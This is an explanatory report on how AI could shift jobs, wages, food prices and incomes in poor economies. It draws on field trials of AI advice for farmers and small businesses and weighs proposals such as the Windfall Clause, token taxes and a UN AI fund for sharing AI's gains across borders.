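Informal employment grows whether AI replaces workers (an elasticity of 1.5) or helps them (0.8). When AI helps workers, informal employment grows slightly faster than formal employment because richer customers buy more local services. A rise in informality therefore does not prove that AI is destroying formal jobs. Wages are a better guide because they rise almost four times as much when AI helps workers as when it replaces them.

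Nobody has measured this elasticity for AI in Latin America, and the model's range of 0.8 to 1.6 comes from indirect evidence. For industrial robots, the correlation that Alonso and colleagues found between wages and robot use implies an elasticity of about 1.65, which would be above the main threshold. The elasticity for advanced AI would probably be well above that threshold.

The model also has only one household, which supplies both formal and informal workers and shares all the income, so it can't show whether existing food sellers lose while former clerks gain. The calculations of who contributes to the gains aren't reliable either, because they show informal income falling when AI helps workers, even though informal employment and wages both rise in that case.

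Even the rise in wages may not hold for a large change, because the simulations cover a 1 per cent fall in the price of AI and use equations that are accurate only for small changes. If firms adopt AI for reasons other than its price, for example because managers are too enthusiastic about it, formal employment falls sharply and foreign debt grows.

The model's main weakness for an economy that exports labour is that it leaves out the use of AI abroad. In the model, exporters always find buyers at the world price, and cheaper AI only reduces their costs. When a foreign insurer cancels its contract with a claims office, the country gets no such saving. Local customers then have less money to spend on informal goods, so the increase in demand that protects wages in the model doesn't happen.

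### How lost wages reduce local spending

The best measurement of how spending spreads through a poor rural economy comes from Kenya, though it tracks the effects of adding money rather than losing it. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) examines a programme by the charity GiveDirectly that gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households. The researchers randomly chose which of 653 villages received money and varied how many villages in each area did, so they could measure effects on neighbours as well as recipients.

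Each dollar from outside raised local economic output by about $2.50. Families who received no money spent about 13 per cent more, mostly because they or their relatives earned more from work. Prices rose by only about 0.1 per cent on average, even though the money equalled more than 15 per cent of the area's annual output. Shopkeepers and millers apparently had spare time and equipment, so they could serve more customers without raising prices much.

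A simplified calculation shows how one dollar can have such a large effect. If people spend a share *m* of each extra dollar on things that their neighbours produce, the total increase in local income is

*m* + *m*^2 + *m*^3 + … = *m*/(1 − *m*)

With *m* at 0.71, a dollar from outside generates about $2.45 of local income. With *m* at 0.5, it generates $1.

Suppose 25 families in a village each lose $40 a month that a relative in the city used to send. If the Kenyan result also worked in reverse, losing this $1,000 a month would reduce the village's own output by another $2,500. The woman who sells soap and cooking oil would then lose much more than the $5 a month in the first example. She might also face new competitors at the market.

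The effect may not work in reverse. Spare capacity is one reason to expect that it does, since a miller with fewer customers stands idle for longer. But the Kenyan families received a large sum within a few months and spent some of it on goods such as metal roofs and furniture, while people who lose a regular income might draw on savings for a while and then grow more of their own food. The estimate of 2.5 is also imprecise and comes from a single rural area. In a city, where people buy more imported goods, *m* would be lower.

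Even with a multiplier of 1, an export wage would support more people than the worker's own family. A former clerk's salary brought new money into the area, but the $56 she now earns from her neighbours does not. Counting how many people found other work or comparing their old and new earnings therefore understates the damage.

### Families that buy food and families that sell it

Many subsistence farmers have no relative in an export job and no stall that sells to wage earners. For them, the price of food may matter more than the loss of export jobs. AI could make food cheaper if it helped large farms abroad grow more. Local food prices could also fall if export factory workers lost their wages and bought less.

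A fall in food prices helps families who buy more food than they sell (net buyers) and hurts those who sell more than they buy (net sellers). The immediate gain is

percentage fall in price × (food bought − food sold)

Food that a family grows and eats doesn't enter the formula, because the family never pays for it or gets paid for it.

| Invented monthly figures | Food grown and eaten | Food sold | Food bought | Gain if food prices fall by 20% |
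|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couple with the maize field and the stall | $60 | $15 | $25 | +$2 |
| Farmer with a larger surplus | $60 | $100 | $20 | −$16 |
| Landless farm worker | $0 | $0 | $60 | +$12 |
| Remote family | $70 | $0 | $5 | +$1 |

The family would look poorer in income statistics, which would now value the couple's home-grown food at $48 instead of $60. But the family would be eating just as well and have $2 more to spend.

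Cheaper food can help farmers, because many of the poorest have so little land that they run out of food before the next harvest and have to buy more. Ivanic and Martin (2008), in *Implications of Higher Global Food Prices for Poverty in Low-Income Countries*, estimated that poverty increased in most of the nine countries they studied when food prices rose between 2005 and 2007. A fall in prices should then reduce poverty, at least at first.

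Cheaper food could help poor buyers at first but hurt some of them later, once wages adjust. If the farmer with a larger surplus earns less, she may hire fewer people or pay them less. A landless worker who earns $40 a month from farm work would lose the whole $12 gain if that income fell by 30 per cent. *Food Prices and Poverty* (Headey, 2018) found that higher food prices tended to reduce poverty over periods of a year or more, probably because farms produced more and rural wages rose.

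### How isolation protects a village

Food prices in a remote village may not follow world prices at all. Suppose a sack of maize costs $20 at the nearest port and moving it between the port and the village costs $8. Traders will bring maize in only if the village price is above $28, and take it out only if the price is below $12. Between those limits, the price depends on the local harvest and what villagers can afford.

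If AI on foreign farms reduces the price at the port to $16, the limits fall to $24 and $8. In a village where maize costs $18, the price doesn't change. But after a bad harvest, families there would pay at most $24 a sack instead of $28. After a very good one, they might have to sell their surplus for as little as $8 instead of $12.

A better road would bring village prices closer to world prices. If transport cost $2 instead of $8, maize in the village could sell for no more than $22 while the port price was $20, and no more than $18 after the port price fell to $16. Buyers would gain more from cheap imports, while farmers with a surplus would face more competition. The road would also make it easier for villagers to sell other crops and travel to work.

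Subsistence households can have less to eat when export workers come home. If the daughter can't live on $56 a month in the city and returns to her parents, six people have to share the food that used to feed five. Each person's share falls by a sixth unless she can make the field produce more. She could help with the weeding, but the family may already have enough people for that. Like the food sellers, subsistence farmers can take in someone who has lost an export job, but they have to share what they already produce.

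## Whether AI raises incomes on small farms and in small firms

Better advice could help a subsistence farm produce more, but the gain would have to be large to replace an export wage. After the daughter lost her claims job, her parents still grew $75 worth of crops a month and cleared $40 from the stall. If AI helped them grow 10 per cent more and earn 15 per cent more from the stall, they would gain $13.50 a month, compared with the $45 they lost.

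A farmer gets even that gain only if she can reach the AI tool and uses it, the advice suits her field, and she can follow it. In a hypothetical district of 1,000 farmers, 400 can reach an AI adviser by phone and 200 of them use it. The advice is right for 150 of those users, and 75 of them can afford to follow it. If those 75 harvest 20 per cent more, the district's average harvest rises by only 1.5 per cent, assuming all the farms had equal harvests to begin with.

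In the IMF working paper *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, Imam and Temple (2026) recommend making AI cheaper to learn and put into practice in weaker economies, not just more accessible. In the example, giving phones to the other 600 farmers would achieve little if they couldn't understand the AI's answers or pay for fertilizer.

### Access without use

By April 2025, nearly 25 per cent of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 0.7 per cent in low-income countries, according to the World Bank. The adoption rate was therefore about 36 times as high in high-income countries, although exposure to AI was only three times as high. If adoption had been proportional to exposure, about 8 per cent of internet users in low-income countries would have adopted ChatGPT.

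These figures count internet addresses, so someone who uses ChatGPT both at home and at work can be counted twice. This probably exaggerates the gap, because people in rich countries own more devices. But the comparison leaves out everyone offline, so the gap between whole populations is wider.

Cost is one reason people with an internet connection don't use AI. Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026), in *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, report that 5 gigabytes of mobile data cost more than 15 per cent of the average person's budget in low-income countries. Food takes about 60 per cent, so the data would use nearly half of what remains. Fewer than 5 per cent of people in these countries had basic digital skills in 2023, and AI models are often less accurate in the languages spoken there. Offline tools avoid the data cost, but farmers still need a suitable phone.

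Small formal firms are further ahead. For its 2026 report, the World Bank surveyed firms with at least five workers in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Thailand and the United States.

| Firms that recently used an AI chatbot | Average of six developing countries | United States |
|---|---|---|
| All surveyed firms | 20% | 34% |
| 5 to 19 workers | 17% | 24% |
| 20 or more workers | 27% | 51% |

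Even among Nigerian firms that keep their records mainly by hand, 21 per cent use AI in some form, mostly chatbots on a phone. More advanced use is rarer. In the six developing countries, 10 per cent of firms use AI agents or automate part of their work, compared with 24 per cent in the United States.

But the survey leaves out informal firms, farms and any business with fewer than five workers, where most people in poor countries work, so it can't show whether these workers use AI. Alayande reports that African informal workers use it for simple accounts, branding and social media posts, but much less than other sectors do. The AI strategies of Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa contain no concrete measures to change that.

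### Whose time AI saves

In a July 2026 IMF working paper, *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen measure which workers' tasks people use AI for, rather than which tasks AI could do. They use data from the AI company Anthropic on conversations with its chatbot, Claude. Anthropic matched samples of about a million conversations to occupational tasks, and Claude estimated how long each task takes with and without AI. Fan and Nguyen then calculated how the time saved is spread across high-paid and low-paid occupations in each country.

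Their AI concentration index runs from −1 to 1. It is positive when the savings go disproportionately to better-paid occupations. If all the savings go to one occupational group, the formula simplifies to

2 × (*R* − 0.5)

where *R* is the position of the group's midpoint when all workers line up from the lowest-paid occupation to the highest. Suppose professionals are the best-paid 4 per cent of workers in a poor country and do all the work that AI speeds up. Their midpoint is 98 per cent of the way up, so the index is 0.96.

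The index is 0.98 in Tanzania, 0.84 in India, 0.78 in Kenya and 0.49 in the United States. Fan and Nguyen conclude that a small group of professionals generates almost all the value of AI use in developing economies, while the value is spread more broadly in rich countries.

Most of the gap between Tanzania and the United States comes from how few professionals Tanzania has. Professionals account for 84 per cent of the time saved in the United States too, but they make up 23 per cent of workers there and rank below managers, so the American index would be only 0.53 even if they had all the savings.

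The data also understate how varied AI use is in poor countries. To protect privacy, Anthropic hides tasks that few people in a country use Claude for, so rare uses are missing from the data for countries with few users. In 20 of the 81 countries that Fan and Nguyen could follow over time, every conversation they could classify belonged to a single occupational group, which is hard to believe. Their data also come only from Claude's consumer website, so a farmer who asks a WhatsApp adviser built on an AI model would not appear.

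The time saved with AI is worth about 4.2 per cent of GDP in high-income countries, 0.6 per cent in middle-income countries and 0.1 per cent in low-income countries. These estimates depend on rough guesses about how many conversations people have with all AI systems, and each hour saved is valued at the occupation's usual wage, whatever the worker does with it.

When professionals use AI, other people can still benefit. Mahler and colleagues report that IT workers and teachers account for nearly three-quarters of AI use in middle-income countries. A teacher who plans better lessons with AI may help 40 pupils who have never used it.

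### An AI mentor for Kenyan businesses

The best test of AI advice for small businesses in a poor country took place in Kenya in 2023. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 business owners through Facebook advertisements. The owners ran businesses such as fast-food joints, poultry farms and computer shops, with monthly profits mostly between about $15 and $340.

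The researchers randomly gave half of the owners an AI mentor on WhatsApp, built on GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other half got a standard business guide. 80 per cent of the owners had never used generative AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*. Almost all the owners answered four surveys over the next two months.

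On average, the mentor had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. The main estimate in the 2024 draft was a gain of 0.05 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.06 to 0.16). That range excludes gains as large as those AI has brought in writing and customer support, but includes an effect as large as that of ordinary business training.

The average combines opposite results for weaker and stronger businesses. With the mentor, owners whose businesses were performing below the median before the trial did nearly 10 per cent worse, while those above it did about 15 per cent better, although the evidence for that gain is weaker. The difference between the two groups is statistically significant.

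Suppose one shop's monthly profit rises by 15 per cent, from $200 to $230, while another's falls by 10 per cent, from $40 to $36. Their combined profit rises by about 11 per cent, but the poorer owner is worse off.

The 2024 draft explained this by suggesting that weaker owners asked for help with harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, instead finds that the two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice but chose to follow different parts of it. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) adds that weaker owners tended to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, which could lower revenue or raise costs.

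A price cut can reduce a seller's profit, as the soap stall illustrates. Suppose the mother buys goods for $155 a month and sells them for $200, earning $45. If she cuts her prices by 10 per cent and sells the same amount, she takes in $180 and earns only $25. She would have to sell 80 per cent more to earn $45 again. A shop with a bigger profit margin could follow the same advice with less risk.

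She also differs from most people in the trial. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. The result for weaker businesses is a warning for people like her, but the trial can't show whether she would do better or worse than those owners. Today's models would probably give better advice than GPT-4 did in 2023, but she would still have to tell them about her margins and customers and decide which suggestions to ignore.

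Small firms might gain more from AI if they learned how other businesses use it. The World Bank describes a study of start-ups in middle- and high-income countries, in which an accelerator programme told some firms how others had used AI successfully. This raised adoption by 44 per cent and almost doubled revenue. But a start-up in an accelerator already has advisers and ambitious plans, so a market trader might gain much less.

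### Weather forecasts and farm advice in India

The strongest evidence on weather forecasts for Indian farmers comes from a trial of a monsoon forecast made without today's AI models. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, studied 250 villages in the southern state of Telangana. They randomly assigned 100 to receive a forecast of when the monsoon would start, 50 to receive an insurance offer and 100 to receive neither. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research issued the forecast about 40 days ahead, early enough for farmers to change what they planted.

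Farmers respond differently to the same forecast because they start with different expectations. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials, summarizes the effects of a forecast of an average monsoon in *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*. Farmers who had expected an earlier start, and so a longer season, cut the land they cultivated by 22 per cent. Those who had expected a later start increased it by 21 per cent and were 36 per cent more likely to grow a cash crop.

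Families in the forecast villages ate food worth 7 per cent more per person than families in the comparison villages, where each person's food was worth $13.22 a month. For a family of five, the gain is a little under $5 a month. That is valuable because forecasts are cheap, but it is only about a tenth of the $45 that the family with the maize field lost. The trial found no clear overall increase in farm profits, partly because floods destroyed some crops.

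News reports and publicity have made these results sound larger than they are. *How AI Weather Forecasts Are Transforming Farming In Telangana* (Kulkarni, 2026) reports that AI forecasts saved small farmers up to $560, and attributes the figure to the World Bank. The same figure appears in an earlier summary of the Telangana trial by Burlig, Jina and colleagues. It applies only to the third of farmers who got bad news about the season. Their gain came mainly from halving their debts, and their farm profits fell. The 2025 paper calls its overall savings estimates imprecise.

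The University of Chicago says that early forecasts "nearly doubled" farmers' annual incomes. That claim is hard to reconcile with a 7 per cent rise in food consumption and no clear rise in farm profits.

In 2025, the Indian government texted AI forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to 38 million farmers. According to the University of Chicago's *Artificial Intelligence Is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change*, researchers produced the forecasts by combining models from Google and the European weather centre ECMWF with India's historical rainfall records. According to *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026), they judged the models on how well they predicted the date when continuous rain starts in each area, because farmers need to know that date. The forecasts also predicted an unusual dry spell. The Telangana trial suggests that accurate forecasts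 like these can help farmers, but the number of messages sent does not show that incomes rose.

Advice about how to farm has also raised harvests. In the Indian state of Odisha, farmers with access to a digital advice service called Ama Krushi harvested nearly 10 per cent more than a comparison group in a year when heavy rain flooded many fields. The Devex opinion article *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive* estimates that the service generates $9 to $15 of profit for every dollar spent on it. The profit data are from 2021, before modern chatbots. If the service cost $1.50 per farmer a year, which is an invented figure, each farmer would earn about $14 to $23 more a year, a small amount despite the very high return.

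### Advice that a farmer can't afford to follow

Poor countries lack farm advisers. According to Pethe's *An Agronomist in Every Pocket* (2026), there are about 1,150 farmers for each government adviser in India and 5,000 in Kenya. Many Indian farmers instead ask the shops that sell them seeds and chemicals, and those shops have a reason to recommend more of both. A chatbot could give cheaper and less biased advice if its developers don't also depend on selling farm supplies.

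A chatbot from the non-profit Digital Green has reached 460,000 farmers and advisers in five countries, according to the World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?*. But in many countries in sub-Saharan Africa, fewer than 10 per cent of farmers use any digital farming technology. Developers also have to adapt the tools to each place. The International Food Policy Research Institute's *Generative AI-powered voice technology in agricultural advisory services* describes how this was done for a voice adviser in Telugu, the main language of Telangana.

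Pethe imagines a Kenyan farmer who photographs damaged maize leaves and asks an AI app about them in Kikuyu, her own language. The app correctly identifies fall armyworm, a caterpillar that destroys crops across Africa, but recommends a chemical spray she can't afford.

A loan might help a farmer who can't afford the spray an AI tool recommends, but it would add to her risk. Suppose the spray costs $12 and has an 80 per cent chance of saving $30 worth of maize. If she borrows the $12 for four months at 10 per cent a month, she has to repay $17.57. On average she gains $6.43 (0.8 × $30 − $17.57), but one time in five she loses the maize and still owes the money. A family that is already short of food may reasonably refuse the loan, even if it trusts the diagnosis. Advice that costs nothing to follow, such as when to plant, avoids this problem.

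### Better test scores and later earnings

AI tutors have produced some of the most encouraging results in poor countries. In Ghana, pupils who spent an hour a week with Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp, improved by about 0.37 standard deviations more over eight months than pupils who had only their usual lessons, though the extra hour of maths may explain part of that gain. Google DeepMind reports that eight weeks of teacher-led use of its Gemini tutor raised maths scores in Sierra Leone by 0.26 standard deviations. Stronger pupils there gained the most, as stronger businesses did in Kenya.

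These are gains in learning, and the pupils won't start work for years, so economists can estimate the effect on earnings only by making assumptions about the jobs that will exist. If tutoring raised earnings by 12 per cent, the figure the FII Institute assumes for an extra year of school, someone who would have earned $80 a month would earn $9.60 more. But part of the usual return to schooling comes from certificates that help people get formal jobs, and a few weeks with a tutor don't provide one. If AI also takes over office work, employers may pay less for the skills pupils have learned.

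Better maths skills could still help a trader set prices or a farmer compare loans, but they can't replace the wages a family has lost this year from an export job.

### When everybody gets the same advice

A trial usually gives advice to a small part of a market. If millions of farmers follow the same advice and harvest more, the price of their crops may fall. Suppose all the farmers in a region harvest and sell 10 per cent more. The new price, as a share of the old one, is

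1.1^(−1/*e*)

where *e* is the elasticity of demand, which is higher when sales respond more to price.

| Elasticity of demand | Price | Sales revenue of farmers who follow the advice | Sales revenue of a farmer who doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −17% | −9% | −17% |
| 1 | −9% | 0% | −9% |
| 2 | −5% | +5% | −5% |
| World price, which the region can't affect | 0% | +10% | 0% |

People often don't buy much more of a staple food such as maize when it gets cheaper. If AI advice raises harvests across a region, farmers can therefore earn less from selling more, and those who can't use the advice lose the most. Export crops are safer if the region supplies a small share of the world market, but if AI advisers help coffee growers in every country, the world price of coffee can fall too.

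A subsistence family avoids part of this loss because it eats most of what it grows. With an elasticity of 0.5, the couple with the maize field would be about $8 a month better off, because they would have more surplus to sell and would pay less for the food they buy. The farmer with a larger surplus, who sells $100 of food a month, would roughly break even despite growing 10 per cent more. The landless worker, who spends $60 a month on food, would be about $10 better off if her wages didn't fall. Cheap expertise could therefore reduce hunger even if it did little for farmers' cash incomes.

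Market traders have less protection. Suppose an AI adviser tells every soap seller in town to cut prices by 10 per cent, and customers buy 10 per cent more soap in total. The mother who used to make a profit of $45 a month would make $27.50. Her customers would save about as much as she lost, but many of them are informal workers too, and some sell soap. The Kenyan trial can't measure this effect because its 640 businesses were spread across the country and few competed with each other.

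Other kinds of advice could benefit both sellers and buyers. If AI helps a trader lose less fruit to spoilage, she can lower her prices without earning less. It might also help her find products that nobody else in the market sells, although this advantage would soon disappear if it suggested the same new product to every stall.

Such gains bring in foreign currency only on farms that export, although a country that grows more maize can spend less on importing it.

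## What could carry AI's gains across borders

Suppose the foreign insurer used to pay $400 a month for the daughter's claims work and now pays $60 for software that does it. The insurer saves $340 a month, while the daughter, who now sells meals, earns $120 a month less than she did in the office. The saving could cover her loss almost three times over, but her government can't tax the insurer. The government that can tax it has little electoral reason to compensate her, because she doesn't vote there.

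When the contract ends, her country loses her wage, the tax on her income, $400 a month in foreign currency, and the skills that she and later recruits would have learned. Benefit-sharing proposals would give people or governments a claim on AI's gains in other countries, but they differ in which of these losses they can replace.

### Money, access and ownership

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis describe three things countries could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and the money AI earns. It is simpler to treat the first two together as access, since both give people something to work with. Ownership should be a separate category, because shareholders can gain without anyone having to decide each year to share.

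Money from abroad always supplies foreign currency. It can also replace wages if it goes to households, or tax revenue if it goes to the treasury, but the same dollar can't replace both. Access to models, computing power and know-how can replace some of the lost skills, but it earns foreign currency only if people use it to produce exports. Owning shares can provide foreign currency and public revenue for decades, but somebody has to buy the shares or give them away.

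### What 1 per cent of revenue would buy

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. A year at that rate would bring in $68 billion, and 1 per cent of that is $680 million. Divided equally among the about 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day, the money would give each of them 85 cents a year. The family of five with the maize field, which lost $45 a month, would get 35 cents a month.

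If the same $680 million went only to families who had lost an export wage, it could replace $45 a month in full for about 1.26 million of them. One company's 1 per cent is therefore too little to provide a basic income for the world's poor, but it could pay for a serious insurance scheme.

Korinek and Stiglitz would welcome a universal basic income that covered everyone in the world. Paying just the poorest 800 million people $1 a day would cost $292 billion a year, far more than all the aid that rich countries gave in 2025.

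Whether a company pays a share of its profits or of its revenue matters as much as the percentage. Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million in one quarter, so a share of its profits would have raised nothing. One per cent of its revenue would have raised $170 million, but it would have increased the operating loss by 30 per cent, which investors would have had to cover.

### The Windfall Clause

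The best-known proposal for sharing profits is the Windfall Clause, a promise by an AI company to donate part of any extremely large future profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) suggests a scale that works like income tax, with brackets set as shares of world output. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent of any profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of those between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent of those above that.

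In their example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes about $24 billion on profits in the 1 per cent bracket and $464 billion on profits in the 20 per cent bracket, or $488 billion in total. The table applies the same scale to a world output of $120 trillion, which is close to today's.

| Company's yearly profit | Amount owed | Per person, for 800 million people |
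|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | $0 |
| $200 billion | $0.8 billion | $1 |
| $1 trillion | $8.8 billion | $11 |
| $3 trillion | $371 billion | $464 |

The clause raises large sums only if one company becomes enormous. A single company earning $3 trillion would owe $371 billion, while ten rivals earning $300 billion each would owe $18 billion in total. Poor countries could lose just as many export orders in either case. Strong competition would also share the gains by lowering the price of AI, but mainly with the people who buy it.

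The proposal relies on companies signing early, while huge profits still seem unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues assume a 1 per cent chance of the 2060 windfall and put the expected cost of signing at $649 million in today's value, about 60 per cent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. If a company thinks the chance is 10 per cent, the expected cost rises to $6.5 billion, so the promise becomes harder to obtain as the windfall becomes more likely.

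*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model of companies racing to build powerful AI, a shared stake in the outcome reduces the pressure to cut corners on safety. Companies benefit from joining the clause in a wide range of scenarios, and they rarely want to withdraw when they learn how far ahead or behind they are.

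OpenAI's history is less encouraging, because the company changed its rule for sharing a windfall. In 2019 it capped the returns its investors could earn, with anything above the cap going to its non-profit parent. It removed the cap in 2025, before any investor had come near it, and left the non-profit with a stake of about 26 per cent. That stake may still make the non-profit very rich.

No leading AI company has announced signing a Windfall Clause. O'Keefe and colleagues also leave open who would distribute the money, so a company that signed could keep its promise and still spend everything on retraining workers in its own country.

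### Taxing profits where the users are

Taxes could carry AI's gains across borders without depending on companies' goodwill. At present, however, a company can serve customers in Kenya and book the profit elsewhere. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest using a formula to divide each multinational's worldwide profit among countries, so that every country can tax its share.

The formula for dividing a company's profit among countries could matter more than the tax rate. Suppose an AI company makes a profit of $10 billion, and a poor country accounts for 0.1 per cent of its sales and 1 per cent of its users, most of whom use the free version. Under a formula based only on sales, the country can tax $10 million of the profit, which raises $2.5 million at a rate of 25 per cent. A formula that gives equal weight to sales and users raises $13.75 million at the same rate. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that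 a formula based only on sales may disadvantage developing countries, although it is harder to manipulate.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes a tax on the use of AI. It argues that this would let countries without advanced chips or AI companies collect some revenue, since they have nothing to tax at the source. The tax would also bring in revenue even while AI companies make losses.

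But if AI is taxed where its users live, the revenue doesn't go to the people who lost work. The foreign insurer uses the claims software, so the insurer's government collects the tax. The daughter's country could tax only the AI that its own people use, and people in low-income countries use very little. If businesses there spent 0.1 per cent of a $20 billion GDP on foreign AI each year, a 5 per cent tax would raise $1 million. Those businesses might end up paying the tax themselves through higher prices.

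The global minimum tax has a similar weakness. Dozens of countries now apply a minimum rate of 15 per cent to large multinationals. If a company books $30 million of profit from Kenyan customers in a country that taxes it at 5 per cent, the extra 10 per cent, or $3 million, goes to the low-tax country or the company's home country, and Kenya gets none of it. In January 2026, governments also agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the main cross-border rules, although countries can still top up the tax on profits booked within their own borders. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that a minimum tax on capital might have a different benefit, by encouraging companies to invent technologies that use more labour.

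Developing countries have more influence in the talks on a UN tax convention. *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) describes a general framework with two protocols, one on taxing cross-border services, including digital ones, and one on tax disputes. Negotiators have three years and nine sessions to finish. By September 2026 they had formal drafts of all three agreements and about a year left, according to *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (Eurodad, 2026). *Africa Fights for a Fair Share of Global Tax* (Fabricius, 2026) reports that African governments want multinationals to pay tax where they do business, but that fundamental differences remain.

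The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, walked out of the talks in February 2025. The treaty could still help its members tax payments that leave their own countries, but it couldn't make the United States share the tax it collects from AI companies at home.

### Computing power, open models and the UN fund

Most UN efforts concern access to AI. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) proposes a Global Fund for AI that would start with $1 billion to $3 billion. The fund would help the countries with the least AI capacity acquire some computing power, data, trained staff and a national AI strategy within two to four years. In 2024, 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no such strategy.

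Contributions would be voluntary. One idea is for technology companies to donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of their transactions. Raising $3 billion a year at the higher rate would require $6 trillion of transactions a year. The United Nations points to Unitaid, a health agency that has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 from a charge on airline tickets. But passengers have to pay that charge, and it has still raised only about $130 million a year.

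Another option is to copy the bonds that pay for vaccines. Donor governments make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, investors buy bonds backed by those pledges, and the vaccine alliance Gavi gets the money at once. If donors promised $100 million a year for 15 years and investors accepted 4 per cent interest, a fund could spend $1.1 billion immediately. This would suit a shock in which poor countries lose jobs early and gain from AI later.

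Progress has been slow. UN News (2026) reported that in February 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres set a $3 billion target for the fund, less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue. According to UN News' *Guterres* (2026), he said in July that he would soon present recommendations for the fund, and more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a training network. The fund was still a proposal in late November, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

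Participants at the same November summit, in Barbados, also proposed regional pools of AI chips that governments, businesses and foundations would fund together (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends that development banks and donors share the cost of similar public computing centres, which would give priority to public-interest projects.

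| Proposal | What triggers it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | One company's profits pass 0.1% of world output | No leading AI company has announced that it has signed |
| UN protocol on cross-border services | Sales to customers in the taxing country | Formal draft, deadline in 2027 |
| Global minimum tax | A large company pays less than 15% somewhere | In force in dozens of countries, American groups largely exempt |
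| Token tax | Use of AI | Research proposal |
| Global Fund for AI | Donors volunteer money | Proposed, with a $3 billion target |
| Regional chip pools | Governments, companies and foundations agree to pay | Proposed in November 2026 |

Governments mentioned AI in 128 of 194 speeches at the UN General Assembly in September, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that South Korea's president proposed a "Global AI Universal Basic Society", in which everyone would benefit from AI in areas such as health care and social security. But the White House science adviser warned the Security Council that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". In February, the United States and Paraguay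 had cast the only votes against a UN scientific panel on AI, AP (2026) reported. Since the United States opposed even a scientific panel, it seems unlikely to accept an international claim on its companies' profits.

Markets already spread access to AI without a UN fund. Anyone can run and adapt open models, and Clare and colleagues note that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded them hundreds of millions of times. Some subsidies may therefore pay for access that people would have gained anyway. Subsidies would be better spent on things companies have little reason to supply, such as data in small languages or tools that work offline.

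Open models can also keep prices down. If competition from open models cut the foreign supplier's share of the saving in Levy Yeyati's example from 15 to 5 per cent, the price of a task would fall from $2.35 to $1.45, and the 90-cent difference would stay in the buyer's country. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that developing countries set up a joint competition authority, since many AI companies are worth more than a single country's annual output. They also favour shorter patents in poor countries, though patents matter less for AI than for medicines because a company can keep its algorithm secret.

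### Owning a share

A country that expects to lose from AI could protect itself by owning part of the companies that gain. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that firms that receive government support or use publicly funded research should give shares to a national fund. That works for the United States or China, but Malawi doesn't fund the research behind the leading AI models. Clare and colleagues mention an international version, an "AI Growth Bond" that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends worldwide.

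To pay each of 20 million people $5 a month, a fund that spends 4 per cent of its value a year would need $30 billion, more than the annual output of many low-income countries. Share prices already reflect the profits investors expect, so a country that buys shares now will gain a lot only if AI companies do better than investors think.

Owning foreign shares is useful insurance for poor countries because the shares would pay off if AI companies did well, which is when these countries could lose the most work. A government with copper revenue could put part of its savings into a broad fund of foreign shares instead of lending it all to rich governments. If AI companies did badly, the country would lose some savings but would probably keep more of its export jobs. A government that has to borrow to buy shares, or needs the money for clinics this year, cannot reasonably do this.

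### What Europe and the IMF paid for lost exports

Rich countries have compensated poor ones for lost exports before. In 1975, the European Community set up a fund called STABEX for its former colonies and other partners in Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific. It covered crops such as coffee, cocoa and groundnuts. In general, a country could claim if a product earned at least 7.5 per cent of its export revenue and those earnings fell at least 7.5 per cent below their average for the previous four years. The thresholds were lower for the poorest countries, which didn't have to repay the money, and from 1990 no country had to.

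The first five-year budget was about 375 million units of account, a forerunner of the euro. The scheme promised automatic payments out of this fixed budget. When prices fell for many countries at once in 1980, valid claims came to about twice the money available, so countries got roughly half of what they were due under the formula. The same thing happened after the coffee and cocoa slump of the late 1980s. Payments usually arrived a year or more after the loss, by which time prices had sometimes recovered. Europe closed the scheme in 2000.

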